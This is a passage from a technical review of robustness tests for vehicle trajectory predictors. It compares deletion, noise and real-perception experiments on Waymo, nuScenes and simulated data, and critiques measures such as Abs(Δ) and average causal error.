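A predictor that draws random samples gives a slightly different forecast each time, even for an unaltered scene. These differences would raise Abs(Δ) too, because it counts every change as positive. Spieker and colleagues therefore ran YNet eight times on each original scene and flagged a mirrored forecast only if its distance from the originals was significantly larger than the usual distance between runs.

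For forecasts of 4.8 seconds, a test on the Wasserstein distance between whole forecasts flagged 61% of comparisons when the scenes were mirrored vertically. The same kind of test flagged only 27% when applied to the error of the best trajectory, and 65% when applied to the average error of all 20 trajectories. For forecasts of 30 seconds, however, the test on the Wasserstein distance flagged 34%, and the test on the best trajectory flagged 43%. This may be because repeated forecasts differ more over a long horizon, which makes any extra difference harder to detect. Comparing whole forecasts is therefore not always more sensitive than comparing only the error of the best trajectory.

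### Average causal error

A predictor that ignores every context agent would get a perfect score on all the stability measures after a deletion. Roelofs and colleagues deleted causal agents partly to guard against this. Wayformer had the lowest trajectory-set minADE after they deleted non-causal agents, but also after they deleted causal ones. They took this as a sign that its predictions change less after deletions in general.

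Liu and colleagues instead compare the change in the forecast with the change in the true path. Let $\hat{y}$ be the forecast for the original scene, $\hat{y}_i$ the forecast without agent i, and $\mathcal{E}_i$ the true causal effect of that agent. Over N agents, the average causal error is

$$\mathrm{ACE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl\lvert\, d(\hat{y},\hat{y}_i)-\mathcal{E}_i\Bigr\rvert$$

A predictor can score badly on ACE by reacting too little or too much. Suppose a pedestrian has a causal effect of 5 m and a parked car has none. If deleting the pedestrian moves the forecast by 2 m, the error is 3 m. If deleting the parked car moves it by 0.3 m, the error is 0.3 m. ACE is the average of the two errors, 1.65 m.

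However, ACE compares only the sizes of the two changes. If removing the pedestrian should put the car 5 m further along the road on average, but the forecast puts it 5 m further back, the error is zero. ACE also assumes that the forecast is a single trajectory, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Applying it to a forecast with six modes would require choosing a distance between sets of trajectories, which raises all the problems described above. Computing ACE also requires the car's true path both with and without each agent, which a simulator can supply but a recording can't.

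Its values are also hard to compare between kinds of agents, because some of the difference comes from how the kinds are defined. A predictor that ignored all its neighbours would have an error below 0.02 for non-causal agents, whose true effects are below 0.02 by definition, and above 0.1 for causal agents. Liu and colleagues found errors roughly ten times smaller for non-causal agents than for causal ones, and concluded that recent models are already partly robust to the removal of a single non-causal agent. But the tested models had errors of 0.024 to 0.049 for non-causal agents, slightly worse than if they had ignored every neighbour. The conclusion still seems right for single deletions, since the excess error is tiny, but the tenfold gap is weak evidence for it.

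### When the recorded path is out of date

Abs(Δ) scores both forecasts against the recorded path y. After a deletion, the correct reference is $y^R$, the path the driver would have taken without the deleted agents. Using y instead can change the measured error by at most the distance between the two paths, which is the causal effect of the deleted group. This change is zero if the deleted agents had no influence, but it can outweigh everything else in the score if they were causal.

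In the previous section's example, a car slows for a pedestrian whose causal effect is 5 m. Two predictors that output one trajectory each could both forecast this scene perfectly but respond differently when the pedestrian is removed from the input. If one correctly forecasts that the car will keep its speed, its error against the recording rises from 0 to 5 m. If the other still forecasts that the car will slow down, its error against the recording stays at 0 m, although its forecast is now wrong by 5 m.

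A high Abs(Δ) after causal agents are deleted could mean that the predictor responded correctly to the change or that it failed. A fall in error is also ambiguous, because where the deleted agents had affected the driver's path, the forecast may have moved closer to a path that was no longer correct. The error of MultiPath++ fell in about 43% of scenes after this deletion. Multimodal forecasts make the results even harder to interpret, since a predictor that forecasts both slowing down and driving on may keep the same minADE whether or not the pedestrian is deleted.

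Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that removing causal agents can change the correct path, and they use this deletion to check that models react at all. Jost and colleagues added a filter for agent information to two predictors, found that the relative Abs(Δ) after the deletion of causal agents fell by 6% and 10%, and counted this as an improvement. It might be one, but the relative Abs(Δ) would also fall if the predictors had become less responsive to agents that matter. It fell after the deletion of non-causal agents too, which is easier to accept as an improvement.

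In a simulator, researchers can avoid the problem by running the altered scene and scoring the new forecast against $y^R$, the true path in that scene. Liu and colleagues write the CausalAgents measure this way, using the true path for each scene. The Waymo recordings do not contain $y^R$, so when Roelofs and colleagues delete 35 supposedly non-causal cars, the error in the score can be as large as the combined effect of those cars.

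### Registering changed probabilities

None of minADE, Abs(Δ), IoU and trajectory-set minADE depends on the probabilities of the modes. If a deletion leaves the modes unchanged but swaps the probabilities of two of them, so that the probability of going straight rises from 0.3 to 0.7, all four measures show no change.

Some ordinary accuracy scores do use probabilities. Roelofs and colleagues report mAP and the overlap rate before and after deleting non-causal agents, but only as dataset averages, so gains in some scenes can cancel losses in others. The overlap rate also depends only on the most probable mode. With two modes, it can change when one mode's probability drops from 0.51 to 0.49, but not when it drops from 0.95 to 0.51.

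Jost and colleagues mostly use negative log-likelihood to estimate each agent's effect, because it covers every aspect of the forecast. It is −log p(y), where p is the forecast's probability density and y is the true path, so it depends on the predicted positions, the spread around them and the probabilities. If only one predicted mode is near the true path and its probability doubles, the score improves by log 2, or about 0.69, even though no predicted trajectory has moved. But if probability shifts from a left turn to a right turn while the driver goes straight, the score hardly changes. The score also has no natural zero. *Generating Synthetic Ground Truth Distributions for Multi-step Trajectory Prediction* (2024) points out that it therefore allows only relative comparisons, whereas a Wasserstein distance of zero means a perfect match.

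The Wasserstein distance can take probabilities into account if it measures the work needed to move probability from one forecast to the other. Swapping the probabilities of modes A and B moves 0.4 of the probability over 7.1 m, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 2.8 m. If the two modes were only 0.2 m apart, the same swap would give 0.08 m, which is sensible because the forecast would barely change. Comparing probabilities mode by mode would be much less reliable, since a predictor may list the same manoeuvres in a different order after the deletion.

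A test of this kind would also need a threshold for how much change in a forecast counts as meaningful. Spieker and colleagues' method of repeating the forecast works only for predictors with random output. For deterministic predictors, retrained copies could show how much forecasts vary even when the surrounding vehicles stay the same, although this would take far more computing time.

Even then, a distance of 2.8 m would show only that the forecast had changed. If the deleted pedestrian had been slowing or stopping the car, the predicted probability that the car drives on should rise. To work out by how much, an experimenter would need the range of paths that drivers take with and without the pedestrian. Liu and colleagues' simulator has no randomness, so it gives only one path for each case.

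## What happens when vehicles are removed

Roelofs and colleagues ran four deletion tests on the labelled Waymo scenes. The main test removes every agent that no labeller marked as causal. A milder version removes a random selection of non-causal agents, equal in number to the scene's causal agents. Another test removes static agents, whose recorded positions change by no more than 0.1 m (an allowance for sensor noise). The last removes only the causal agents.

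Switching off an agent's validity flag gives the model the same scene it would receive if the sensors had never detected that agent. The map, the signals and the AV's own history stay the same. Only the static test works without human labels. It removes stationary agents such as parked cars, but it would also remove a broken-down lorry blocking the AV's lane, so it mixes irrelevant agents with some that matter.

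### Deleting all non-causal agents

The main test covered six models. SceneTransformer appears twice among the models trained on all agents because its marginal and joint versions differ only when they forecast several agents.

| Model | Trained to forecast | minADE before | minADE after | Change in mean | Abs(Δ) | Relative Abs(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | AV only | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | +5% | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
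| SceneTransformer | AV only | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | +6% | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | AV only | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | +3% | 0.101 m | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++ | all agents | 0.900 m | 0.945 m | +5% | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, marginal | all agents | 0.305 m | 0.328 m | +8% | 0.081 m | 26.6% |
| SceneTransformer, joint | all agents | 0.493 m | 0.504 m | +2% | 0.170 m | 34.5% |

Every model became less accurate on average, but Abs(Δ) is between 3.5 and 15 times the rise in the mean.

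The result for MultiPath++ seems repeatable. In a separate experiment, Roelofs and colleagues trained another copy of the baseline with about 30,000 validation scenes added to its training data, then tested it on the remaining validation scenes. Its Abs(Δ) was 0.150 m, or 38.0% of its original error.

Other accuracy scores also changed little. The table gives each score before and after the deletion.

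| Model | mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate | Overlap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++, AV only | 0.554 → 0.524 | 6.4% → 6.7% | 18.8% → 19.1% |
| SceneTransformer, AV only | 0.475 → 0.447 | 5.9% → 6.4% | 21.1% → 21.0% |
| Wayformer, AV only | 0.546 → 0.539 | 5.9% → 6.3% | 18.7% → 19.4% |
| MultiPath++, all agents | 0.268 → 0.243 | 14.2% → 15.7% | 16.7% → 17.8% |
| SceneTransformer, marginal, all agents | 0.395 → 0.367 | 9.8% → 11.1% | 19.8% → 20.6% |
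| SceneTransformer, joint, all agents | 0.227 → 0.223 | 28.3% → 28.0% | 19.1% → 20.2% |

mAP fell for all six models, by between 1% and 9%. For the three models that forecast only the AV, the miss rate rose by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, or about one extra miss in every 200 to 330 scenes. These dataset averages are comparable with the 2–8% rise in mean minADE, not with Abs(Δ).

Even before any deletion, the most probable predicted trajectory would have run into another road user in about one in five scenes. Removing the non-causal agents changed this overlap rate by at most about one percentage point. If the scoring still counted collisions with the deleted agents, this small change supports the non-causal labels, since an agent that doesn't affect the driver is rarely in the way.

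### How the changes are spread over scenes

Most scenes barely changed, but a long tail changed by more than 1 m. The standard deviations limit how many scenes that tail can hold. If Abs(Δ) has mean μ and standard deviation σ across scenes, Cantelli's inequality says that

$$\text{share of scenes above } a \ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(a-\mu)^2}$$

For the AV-only MultiPath++, μ is 0.141 m and σ is 0.21 m, so removing irrelevant traffic can have changed the error by more than 1 m in at most 5.6% of scenes. The limit is 3.1% for Wayformer and 1.6% for SceneTransformer. The real shares are probably smaller, but the validation data has roughly 43,000 scenes, so even 1% would be more than 400 scenes.

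MultiPath++'s error fell in about 43% of scenes after either the non-causal or the causal deletion, in 49.6% after the equal-number deletion, and in 51.0% after the static deletion. Roelofs and colleagues call these improvements surprising, particularly when causal agents are deleted, because their tracks should help the forecast.

These shares, Abs(Δ) and the change in the mean together give the average size of the improvements and the losses. After the equal-number deletion, the error fell in the scenes that improved and rose in the scenes that got worse by about the same amount, 6 cm on average. These changes look like random noise. After the deletion of all non-causal agents, both averages were about 14 cm, and the mean error rose only because more scenes got worse than improved.

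Deleting the causal agents improved almost the same share of scenes, but the average improvement was 12 cm and the average loss was 18 cm. MultiPath++ therefore loses useful information when these agents are removed, although part of the loss comes from scoring against a path that the driver might not have taken without them.

Roelofs and colleagues also grouped the scenes by the AV's speed, the share of context agents removed, and the distance from the AV to the nearest removed agent. Models were more sensitive at higher speeds, partly because the same percentage error in speed produces a larger position error when the car is moving faster. If removing agents makes a model predict a speed 5% too high, the predicted position after eight seconds is off by 2 m for a car at 5 m/s and by 8 m for a car at 20 m/s. The results above 45 mph fluctuate because the AV travels that fast in few scenes.

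Sensitivity usually fell when the removed agents were farther away, as it should. Wayformer was the most stable model when every removed agent was distant. SceneTransformer's results were noisier, and it tended to react more to distant agents, which Roelofs and colleagues tentatively attribute to its use of global coordinates.

All the models were also more sensitive in scenes that lost a larger share of their agents. However, a street where 95% of the agents are non-causal may differ in other ways from one where 60% are, so comparing two deletions on the same scenes is a better test.

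### How many agents go, and which ones

Deleting all non-causal agents changed the errors almost as much as deleting the causal ones. Averaged over the six models, Abs(Δ) was 0.131 m for non-causal deletion and 0.145 m for causal deletion. Non-causal deletion removes far more agents, so the similar averages don't necessarily mean that the models can't distinguish agents that matter from agents that don't. When Roelofs and colleagues removed equal numbers, the average for non-causal agents dropped to 0.051 m.

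| Model | Causal agents | All non-causal agents | Equal number of non-causal agents | Static agents | Causal ÷ equal number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++, AV only | 0.153 m | 0.141 m | 0.062 m | 0.094 m | 2.5 |
| SceneTransformer, AV only | 0.068 m | 0.067 m | 0.023 m | 0.043 m | 3.0 |
| Wayformer, AV only | 0.122 m | 0.101 m | 0.042 m | 0.054 m | 2.9 |
| MultiPath++, all agents | 0.231 m | 0.226 m | 0.103 m | 0.161 m | 2.2 |
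| SceneTransformer, marginal, all agents | 0.091 m | 0.081 m | 0.025 m | 0.063 m | 3.6 |
| SceneTransformer, joint, all agents | 0.207 m | 0.170 m | 0.051 m | 0.118 m | 4.1 |
| Average | 0.145 m | 0.131 m | 0.051 m | 0.089 m | 2.8 |

Removing causal agents changed the error 2.8 times as much, on average, as removing the same number of non-causal agents, so the models do treat the two groups differently. IoU, which doesn't depend on the recorded path, supports this. The predictions of the three AV-only models changed considerably more after either of the other deletions than after the deletion of an equal number of non-causal agents.

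The factor of 2.8 probably overstates how well the models identify which agents influence the AV. Causal agents are closer to the AV, and the models react more to nearby agents in general, so even a model that used only distance would react more when causal agents are removed. Removing causal agents can also change the correct path. A fairer control would remove non-causal agents at the same distances as the causal ones.

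The number of agents removed also matters. A typical scene has nearly seven times as many non-causal agents as causal ones, and removing all the non-causal agents changed the error about 2.6 times as much as removing only as many of them as there are causal agents. If each removal raised or lowered the error independently, the typical total change would grow with the square root of the number removed, which also gives a ratio of about 2.6. The match could be a coincidence, since the ratio for individual models ranges from 2.2 to 3.3.

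The 25–38% change may come mostly from many small reactions that add up when an experiment removes most of the vehicles at once. After the equal-number deletion, the relative Abs(Δ) was only 8–16%, and the mean error rose by no more than about 1%. That deletion is more like what happens when a perception system misses a few irrelevant cars.

Deleting static agents raised the mean error by 2–3% for Wayformer and both versions of MultiPath++, but lowered it for all three versions of SceneTransformer. The drop was negligible for the AV-only version, 5% for the marginal version trained on all agents, and 6% for the joint version. The last two improved even though the deletion also removed any stationary agents that affected the driver, so these models were using parked and waiting cars badly in the unaltered scenes.

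### Comparing the three architectures

Among the AV-only models, MultiPath++ was the least stable by both absolute and relative Abs(Δ). SceneTransformer had the smallest absolute change, less than half that of MultiPath++, while Wayformer had a slightly smaller relative change than SceneTransformer. SceneTransformer also changed less than Wayformer in scenes that lost more than 40% of their context agents. Nearly all scenes meet this threshold, because over 70% of the agents are non-causal in 93% of scenes.

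There is only weak evidence that attention handles irrelevant agents better than the pooled vector in MultiPath++. The three models also differ in size, and MultiPath++ has over eight times as many parameters as SceneTransformer. Training matters too, since MultiPath++ had the highest relative Abs(Δ) of the six when trained on the AV alone and the lowest when trained on all agents.

The models rank differently again on trajectory-set minADE, which after the non-causal deletion was 0.014 m for Wayformer, 0.037 m for MultiPath++ and 0.103 m for SceneTransformer. SceneTransformer's forecasts therefore changed despite its small Abs(Δ). For MultiPath++, the value was lower after the causal deletion (0.024 m) than after the non-causal one.

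The marginal and joint SceneTransformers trained on all agents share an architecture, which makes them the clearest comparison. The joint version was less robust. Its Abs(Δ) was 0.170 m, twice that of the marginal version, and its relative Abs(Δ) was 34.5%, compared with 26.6%. Roelofs and colleagues had expected the joint version to be more robust. They suggest that forecasting agents together makes a model attend more to irrelevant ones.

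That may be right, but the joint version also reacted more to the causal agents. When equal numbers of each were removed, its response to causal agents was 4.1 times its response to non-causal ones, the highest ratio in the table. It seems to depend more on surrounding agents in general, and especially on the causal ones. A test that removed only non-causal agents would make it look like one of the worst of the six models and would not show that it is also the most selective.

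### What goes wrong in the worst scenes

*CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) opens with a scene in which the AV turns right. With all the surrounding traffic in the input, SceneTransformer predicts the turn and has a minADE of 0.282 m. When the non-causal agents are removed, none of its predicted trajectories turns right, and minADE rises to 4.17 m. Missing the driver's actual manoeuvre is one of three patterns that Roelofs and colleagues found when they inspected several of the most sensitive scenes.

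Removing vehicles can also lead a model to predict trajectories that break traffic rules. In one example, MultiPath++ predicts sensible trajectories for the original scene, but after the deletion some of them turn right in the middle of a straight road. Unlike a missed turn, an added illegal trajectory may not affect minADE if another trajectory still follows the road. It could still affect a planner that tries to avoid every predicted path.

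The remaining pattern is slowing for no apparent reason, which MultiPath++'s most probable trajectory does in one scene where the road becomes emptier. This example comes from a network that Roelofs and colleagues deliberately trained for too long, continuing to a million steps even though its error on validation data began to rise after 210,000. The copy saved at 210,000 steps did not slow down in the same scene, so the example is weaker evidence about the models in the main results.

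Removing agents can also fix an error in a forecast. In one scene, SceneTransformer failed to predict that the AV would drive forward, possibly because of a non-causal agent ahead of it. When all non-causal agents were removed, the model did predict the forward path. But it also predicted a right turn so wide that a human driver would be unlikely to make it, perhaps because the model could no longer use stationary cars in the cross street to infer where the road was.

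Liu and colleagues' objection that removing a group of cars may change the path a driver would really take is weak in these examples. A driver with fewer cars around might turn right a second earlier, but would still want to turn right, because the route depends on the destination. No change in traffic justifies a turn where there is no road, and an emptier street gives a driver little reason to slow down. The objection is more convincing for the many small changes in speed and position that make up most of the average.

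These scenes were among the most extreme, so they can't show how common each pattern is.

### Removing one agent in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested five predictors in their ORCA simulations by removing one agent at a time. D-LSTM and S-LSTM are recurrent networks that pool information about neighbours, Trajectron++ and STGCNN represent the scene as a graph of agents, and AutoBots uses attention. Each made a single forecast of 12 time steps from 8 steps of history.

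The table gives the error of that forecast on the original scenes, followed by the average causal error (ACE) for each kind of agent.

| Model | Forecast error | ACE, non-causal | ACE, directly causal | ACE, indirectly causal | Directly causal ÷ non-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-LSTM | 0.329 | 0.027 | 0.532 | 0.614 | 20 |
| S-LSTM | 0.314 | 0.031 | 0.463 | 0.523 | 15 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.312 | 0.024 | 0.479 | 0.568 | 20 |
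| STGCNN | 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 | 7 |
| AutoBots | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.595 | 0.616 | 13 |

Liu and colleagues cite a tenfold gap against CausalAgents, but the gap ranges from about 7 times for STGCNN to 20 times for D-LSTM and Trajectron++. The small absolute errors for non-causal agents are better evidence than this ratio, because these agents have almost no true effect by definition.

The two sets of results are closer than the dispute over them suggests. Removing a single non-causal agent gave an ACE between 8% and 18% of each model's forecast error. Removing a handful of non-causal agents from the Waymo scenes gave a relative Abs(Δ) of 8–16%. ACE measures the change in a single trajectory directly, while Abs(Δ) measures the change in the error of the best of six trajectories. But both experiments found a small effect when few agents were removed, and the much larger Waymo figures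 came from removing most of the agents in a scene.

Unlike the Waymo recordings, the simulations show whether a model overestimates or underestimates the effects of causal agents. Liu and colleagues plotted AutoBots' estimated effects against the true ones and found that the model often underestimated them, most severely when an agent had only an indirect effect, through another agent. AutoBots was the most accurate forecaster of the five models, yet it had the largest causal errors. STGCNN had the smallest causal errors and the largest non-causal error, which would fit a model that reacts more to every agent.

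Trajectron++ had the lowest non-causal error, but its error in estimating the effect of directly causal agents was much larger than STGCNN's. This supports Liu and colleagues' main criticism, that a benchmark that tests only irrelevant agents can give good scores to models that ignore people. The simulated agents were pedestrians in an open area, so it is still unclear whether vehicle predictors make the same mistake on real roads.

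### Results for newer predictors

In 2026, Jost and colleagues repeated the causal and non-causal deletions on two later models, MTR (Motion Transformer) and EDA (Evolving and Distinct Anchors). In EDA, the starting points for the trajectories change as the model refines its forecast. The researchers trained each model five times.

| Model | Relative Abs(Δ), non-causal agents removed | Relative Abs(Δ), causal agents removed |
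|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7% ± 1.7% | 61.7% ± 6.3% |
| EDA | 17.0% ± 0.4% | 72.7% ± 1.5% |
| Six models of 2022 | 25–38% | 26–42% |

The newer models appear to react about half as much to irrelevant agents and about twice as much to important ones, but the rows are not strictly comparable. Jost and colleagues trained on 20% of the Waymo data to save computing time. They also don't specify whether they scored only the AV, the only road user the causal labels describe. If they scored other vehicles, an agent labelled causal may have had no influence on the vehicle being scored.

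The original errors also differ, which affects relative Abs(Δ). On the ordinary benchmark, these versions of MTR and EDA had errors of 0.673 and 0.654 m, well above the 0.25–0.39 m of the AV-only models from 2022. If the deletion tests started from similar errors, the non-causal deletion changed the error by about 9 cm for MTR and 11 cm for EDA. In 2022, the changes were 7 cm for SceneTransformer and 10 cm for Wayformer, so the newer models might be no more stable in absolute terms.

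The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the low percentages, because the relative Abs(Δ) of MultiPath++ rose when Roelofs and colleagues cut its training data to 20%.

Comparing deletions within each model avoids the problem that the models had different errors before any deletion. Deleting causal agents changed MTR's error 4.9 times as much as deleting non-causal agents, and EDA's 4.3 times as much. For the six models from 2022, the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.2. This difference probably reflects some real gain in selectivity, unless it comes from the choice of targets. However, a model can react strongly to causal agents without using them well, since Jost and colleagues' Shapley values showed that many individual causal agents made MTR's forecasts worse.

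EDA's non-causal figure varied by only 0.4 percentage points across training runs, so at least for that model, overall sensitivity depends little on the random start of training. Roelofs and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include this spread for its models, so small differences between them, such as Wayformer's 25.7% and SceneTransformer's 26.8%, may not mean anything.

Jost and colleagues also removed every context agent from the inputs of five predictors. Two of these, QEANet and LAformer, used nuScenes, another public driving dataset, where the score is for the best of ten trajectories over six seconds. For BeTop, a joint predictor, they kept the two vehicles being forecast and removed all other agents. The last column gives the error when the model receives only the agents with helpful Shapley values.

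| Model | Dataset | minADE, all agents | minADE, no context agents | Rise | minADE, only helpful agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 m | 1.116 m | 6% | 0.961 m |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 m | 1.024 m | 8% | 0.882 m |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 m | 0.893 m | 28% | 0.695 m |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 m | 0.841 m | 25% | 0.667 m |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.988 m | 1.221 m | 24% | 0.912 m |

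The MTR and EDA rows cover only scenes with at most 24 agents, because Shapley values take a long time to compute. All three Waymo models lose a lot of accuracy without context agents, so a predictor that ignored them would be stable but noticeably less accurate. The nuScenes models lose much less accuracy.

The helpful agents account for part of this difference. For QEANet, adding only those agents to an empty scene cuts the error by 0.155 m, and adding the rest raises it by 0.092 m. For LAformer, the rest undo a little under half of the benefit. The harmful agents undo about a quarter of the benefit for BeTop and only about 3% for MTR and EDA. Jost and colleagues conclude that helpful and harmful agents nearly cancel out, which they consider a critical flaw of current predictors, but that conclusion fits BeTop, MTR and EDA poorly.

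Even these figures overstate the evidence that harmful agents are to blame. Jost and colleagues need the true path to find out which agents help, so no car could make the selection in the last column while driving. Choosing agents after seeing the true path would lower the error even if each agent's effect were pure chance.

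## What happens when vehicles are shifted or their tracks are noisy

Deleting a vehicle simulates only one kind of perception error, in which the sensors never detect it. Real perception systems also locate vehicles slightly wrong, estimate their speed incorrectly, lose them briefly or confuse one with another. Errors of the same size in metres can affect a forecast very differently, so a test of one kind is weak evidence about the others.

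### Kinds of track error

For each change, the last column of the table gives the condition under which the target's driver would still take the same path if the other vehicle had really moved as the altered track shows.

| Change to a track | Perception error it imitates | When the target's true path would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset of the whole track | a detector that places boxes too far to one side, or an error in the AV's own position on the map | no gap that the driver responds to changes much |
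| Independent noise at each time step | small differences in how the detector places the box from frame to frame | cannot be real, because no vehicle jumps about like this |
| Wrong heading or speed | a badly turned box, or a tracker that is slow to register braking | the driver has no reason to respond to that vehicle |
| Broken or swapped track | a truck that briefly hides the vehicle, or a tracker that confuses two neighbours | cannot be real, because vehicles don't vanish or swap places |
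| Late or missed detection | a distant or hidden vehicle | the vehicle is non-causal |

If the change is only a perception error, the recorded path is still the right answer, because the driver responded to the real traffic. The experimenter therefore doesn't need causal labels.

However, the best possible forecast can change. If the tracker loses a pedestrian in front of a car, no predictor can infer from the remaining tracks that the car will stop. A loss of accuracy under noise therefore reflects both the model's own fragility and the information missing from the input.

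An error in a context agent's track affects the forecast only through the model's interaction stage, but an error in the target's own track changes the forecast's starting point and the target's apparent speed. For a target-centred model such as Wayformer, moving the target's track 0.2 m to the left has the same effect as moving the map and every context agent 0.2 m to the right.

### How noise affects speed

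Suppose a car drives at a steady 10 m/s and the tracker records its position every 0.1 s, as in the Waymo data. The car moves 1 m between samples. If every recorded position is 0.2 m too far forward, successive positions are still 1 m apart, so the speed calculated from them is still 10 m/s.

Now suppose each position has its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The difference between two positions contains two independent errors, so the calculated speed has an error with a standard deviation of

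$$\sigma_v=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}=\frac{1.41\times 0.2}{0.1}\approx 2.8\ \text{m/s}$$

A constant speed error of this size would shift the car's predicted position by almost 23 m after eight seconds.

A predictor can estimate speed much more accurately by using the whole second of history. The slope of a straight line fitted through all 11 positions has a typical error of 0.19 m/s, which becomes a position error of 1.5 m after eight seconds. But a model trained on clean tracks may not have learned to average over all the positions, because the last two were enough to calculate speed almost exactly during training.

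If a test on the Waymo data adds noise to the positions but not to the recorded velocities, the model can still get the correct speed from its input. Noise tests are therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which quantities and tracks received noise, in what unit, and whether the errors were independent between time steps.

### Tests with artificial errors

Roelofs and colleagues tested only deletions, because deletion tests more directly how a model handles the causal relationships in a scene. They mention noise in the agents' positions as a possible extension. Noise or shift tests of MultiPath++, SceneTransformer or Wayformer are hard to find, although someone may have run one on an open reimplementation. The available results on noise and shifts are for other predictors.

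*PRECOG* (2019) includes an early test on nuScenes scenes with two vehicles. It added a random vector to other agents' past positions, and its notation suggests that each agent's whole track was shifted by the same vector. At every size of shift tested, a model trained on clean tracks was much more sensitive to the shifts than one trained with similar noise. So a constant offset can matter even though it leaves the speed unchanged. Part of the effect may be unavoidable, because the model also forecasts the shifted vehicle, and a forecast that starts in the wrong place will tend to remain offset.

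Jost and colleagues found much smaller effects when they added Gaussian noise to the inputs of QEANet and LAformer. Without the information filter, the relative Abs(Δ) was 0.75% for QEANet and 1.06% for LAformer at a noise level of 0.2, and 1.48% and 2.06% at 0.4. The filter lowered all four figures. Both models have errors of about 1 m on nuScenes, so the changes amount to only 1 or 2 cm.

Jost and colleagues don't give a unit for the noise levels or say whether they added noise to the target's input trajectory, its neighbours' or both. If the noise was in metres and affected the target's latest position, a 2 cm change in error would be surprisingly small, since moving the start of a forecast by 0.4 m would usually change its error by more. Perhaps the unit was smaller than a metre, or the noise affected only the neighbours. In the second case, a small effect would be expected, because even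 removing every context agent raised the two models' mean error by less than 10%. The results therefore don't show that either model would tolerate 40 cm errors from a real tracker.

Noise did far more damage in a test reported in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026). The paper's model, DSiGAT, predicts each highway vehicle's trajectory and whether it will keep its lane, change left or change right. The table shows how well it recognised these manoeuvres on recordings from the I-80 highway, with noise of standard deviation σ in the input. The F1 score combines the share of predicted manoeuvres that were correct with the share of real ones that the model found.

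| σ | Accuracy | F1, lane keeping | F1, left change | F1, right change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 93.5% | 89.7% | 87.2% |
| 0.05 | 88.6% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 85.3% |
| 0.10 | 86.5% | 91.1% | 85.8% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 82.6% | 88.5% | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| 0.30 | 77.3% | 84.2% | 75.5% | 72.3% |
| 0.50 | 68.0% | 76.3% | 65.3% | 62.5% |

The share of wrong predictions more than triples, from 9.9% to 32.0%, although Asamoah and colleagues emphasise that performance declines gradually. Performance falls most on lane changes, probably because their early signs are small sideways movements that noise can easily hide.

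The test applies the same σ to several kinds of quantity at once. At σ = 0.5, the typical error is 0.5 m in displacements and gaps, 0.5 m/s in speeds and 0.5 m/s² in accelerations. Half a metre hardly matters in a gap of 30 m, but it is a lot for a sideways displacement within a lane, so the test can't show which of these errors made the predictions worse. The noise is also unrealistic, because the gaps between vehicles received their own noise, whereas a real position error would change a vehicle's position and its gaps together. The model was also always given each vehicle's correct lane, which a tracker with large sideways errors could get wrong. Asamoah and colleagues report neither trajectory errors under noise nor results for competing models, so the test doesn't show whether DSiGAT is unusually fragile or robust.

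*Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) tests predictors on tracks with missing positions. It randomly drops up to about 60% of the positions in a track, always keeping the latest one, and fills each gap with the nearest remaining position. It also retrains all the models on tracks with similar gaps. The miss rate then rose by 3.6% in relative terms for the paper's own model, but by 30–40% for LaneGCN and a simpler baseline.

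However, they dropped each position independently, whereas a passing truck hides a vehicle for several steps in a row. With ten past positions, as in the Waymo data, a 60% drop rate would remove all ten only about 0.6% of the time, but all ten are missing whenever the tracker has only just detected a vehicle.

### Forecasting from real perception output

Researchers can avoid these artificial choices by running the predictor on the output of a real detector and tracker. *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon et al., 2023) did this on nuScenes with seven perception systems and two predictors, AgentFormer and LaPred, both trained on curated tracks.

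The main score, mAPf, counts a forecast as correct only if the detected vehicle is within 2 m of its real position and the best forecast ends within 4 m of the true endpoint. Missed vehicles and false detections lower the score. minADE covers only the vehicles that the system found.

| Input tracks | AgentFormer mAPf | AgentFormer minADE | LaPred mAPf | LaPred minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 0.343 | 1.89 m | 0.757 | 1.21 m |
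| Curated positions, identities from a tracker | 0.317 | 1.93 m | 0.730 | 1.35 m |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 0.112 | 2.10 m | 0.285 | 1.60 m |
| VoxelNext (lidar) | 0.096 | 2.13 m | 0.317 | 1.67 m |
| UniAD (cameras) | 0.069 | 2.53 m | 0.180 | 2.14 m |
| MUTR3D, larger version (cameras) | 0.055 | 3.48 m | 0.198 | 1.89 m |

Even with the best perception system for each predictor, mAPf fell by 67% for AgentFormer and 58% for LaPred. The error on detected vehicles (minADE) rose much less, by 12% for AgentFormer and 32% for LaPred with CenterPoint.

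Much of the fall in mAPf must therefore come from vehicles that the systems missed. Judging by the published tracking scores, CenterPoint missed about half of the labelled vehicles and the camera systems missed about two thirds. The rise in minADE probably understates the harm to the remaining forecasts, because easily detected vehicles tend to be close to the AV and have cleaner tracks.

Because Xu and colleagues replaced every track, including the target's own, their results don't show how much of the loss came from errors in surrounding vehicles. They do suggest that missed detections can be far more common than in the milder Waymo deletion test, which removed only a handful of agents. When a predictor receives only half the vehicles, though, many of the missing ones are probably far away.

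Xu and colleagues also added simulated errors to curated tracks, one kind at a time. Position errors of up to 2 m worsened predictions the most, while swapping the identities of nearby vehicles had a smaller effect. The second row of the table is consistent with this, since taking only the identities from a tracker lowered mAPf by 8% for AgentFormer and 4% for LaPred.

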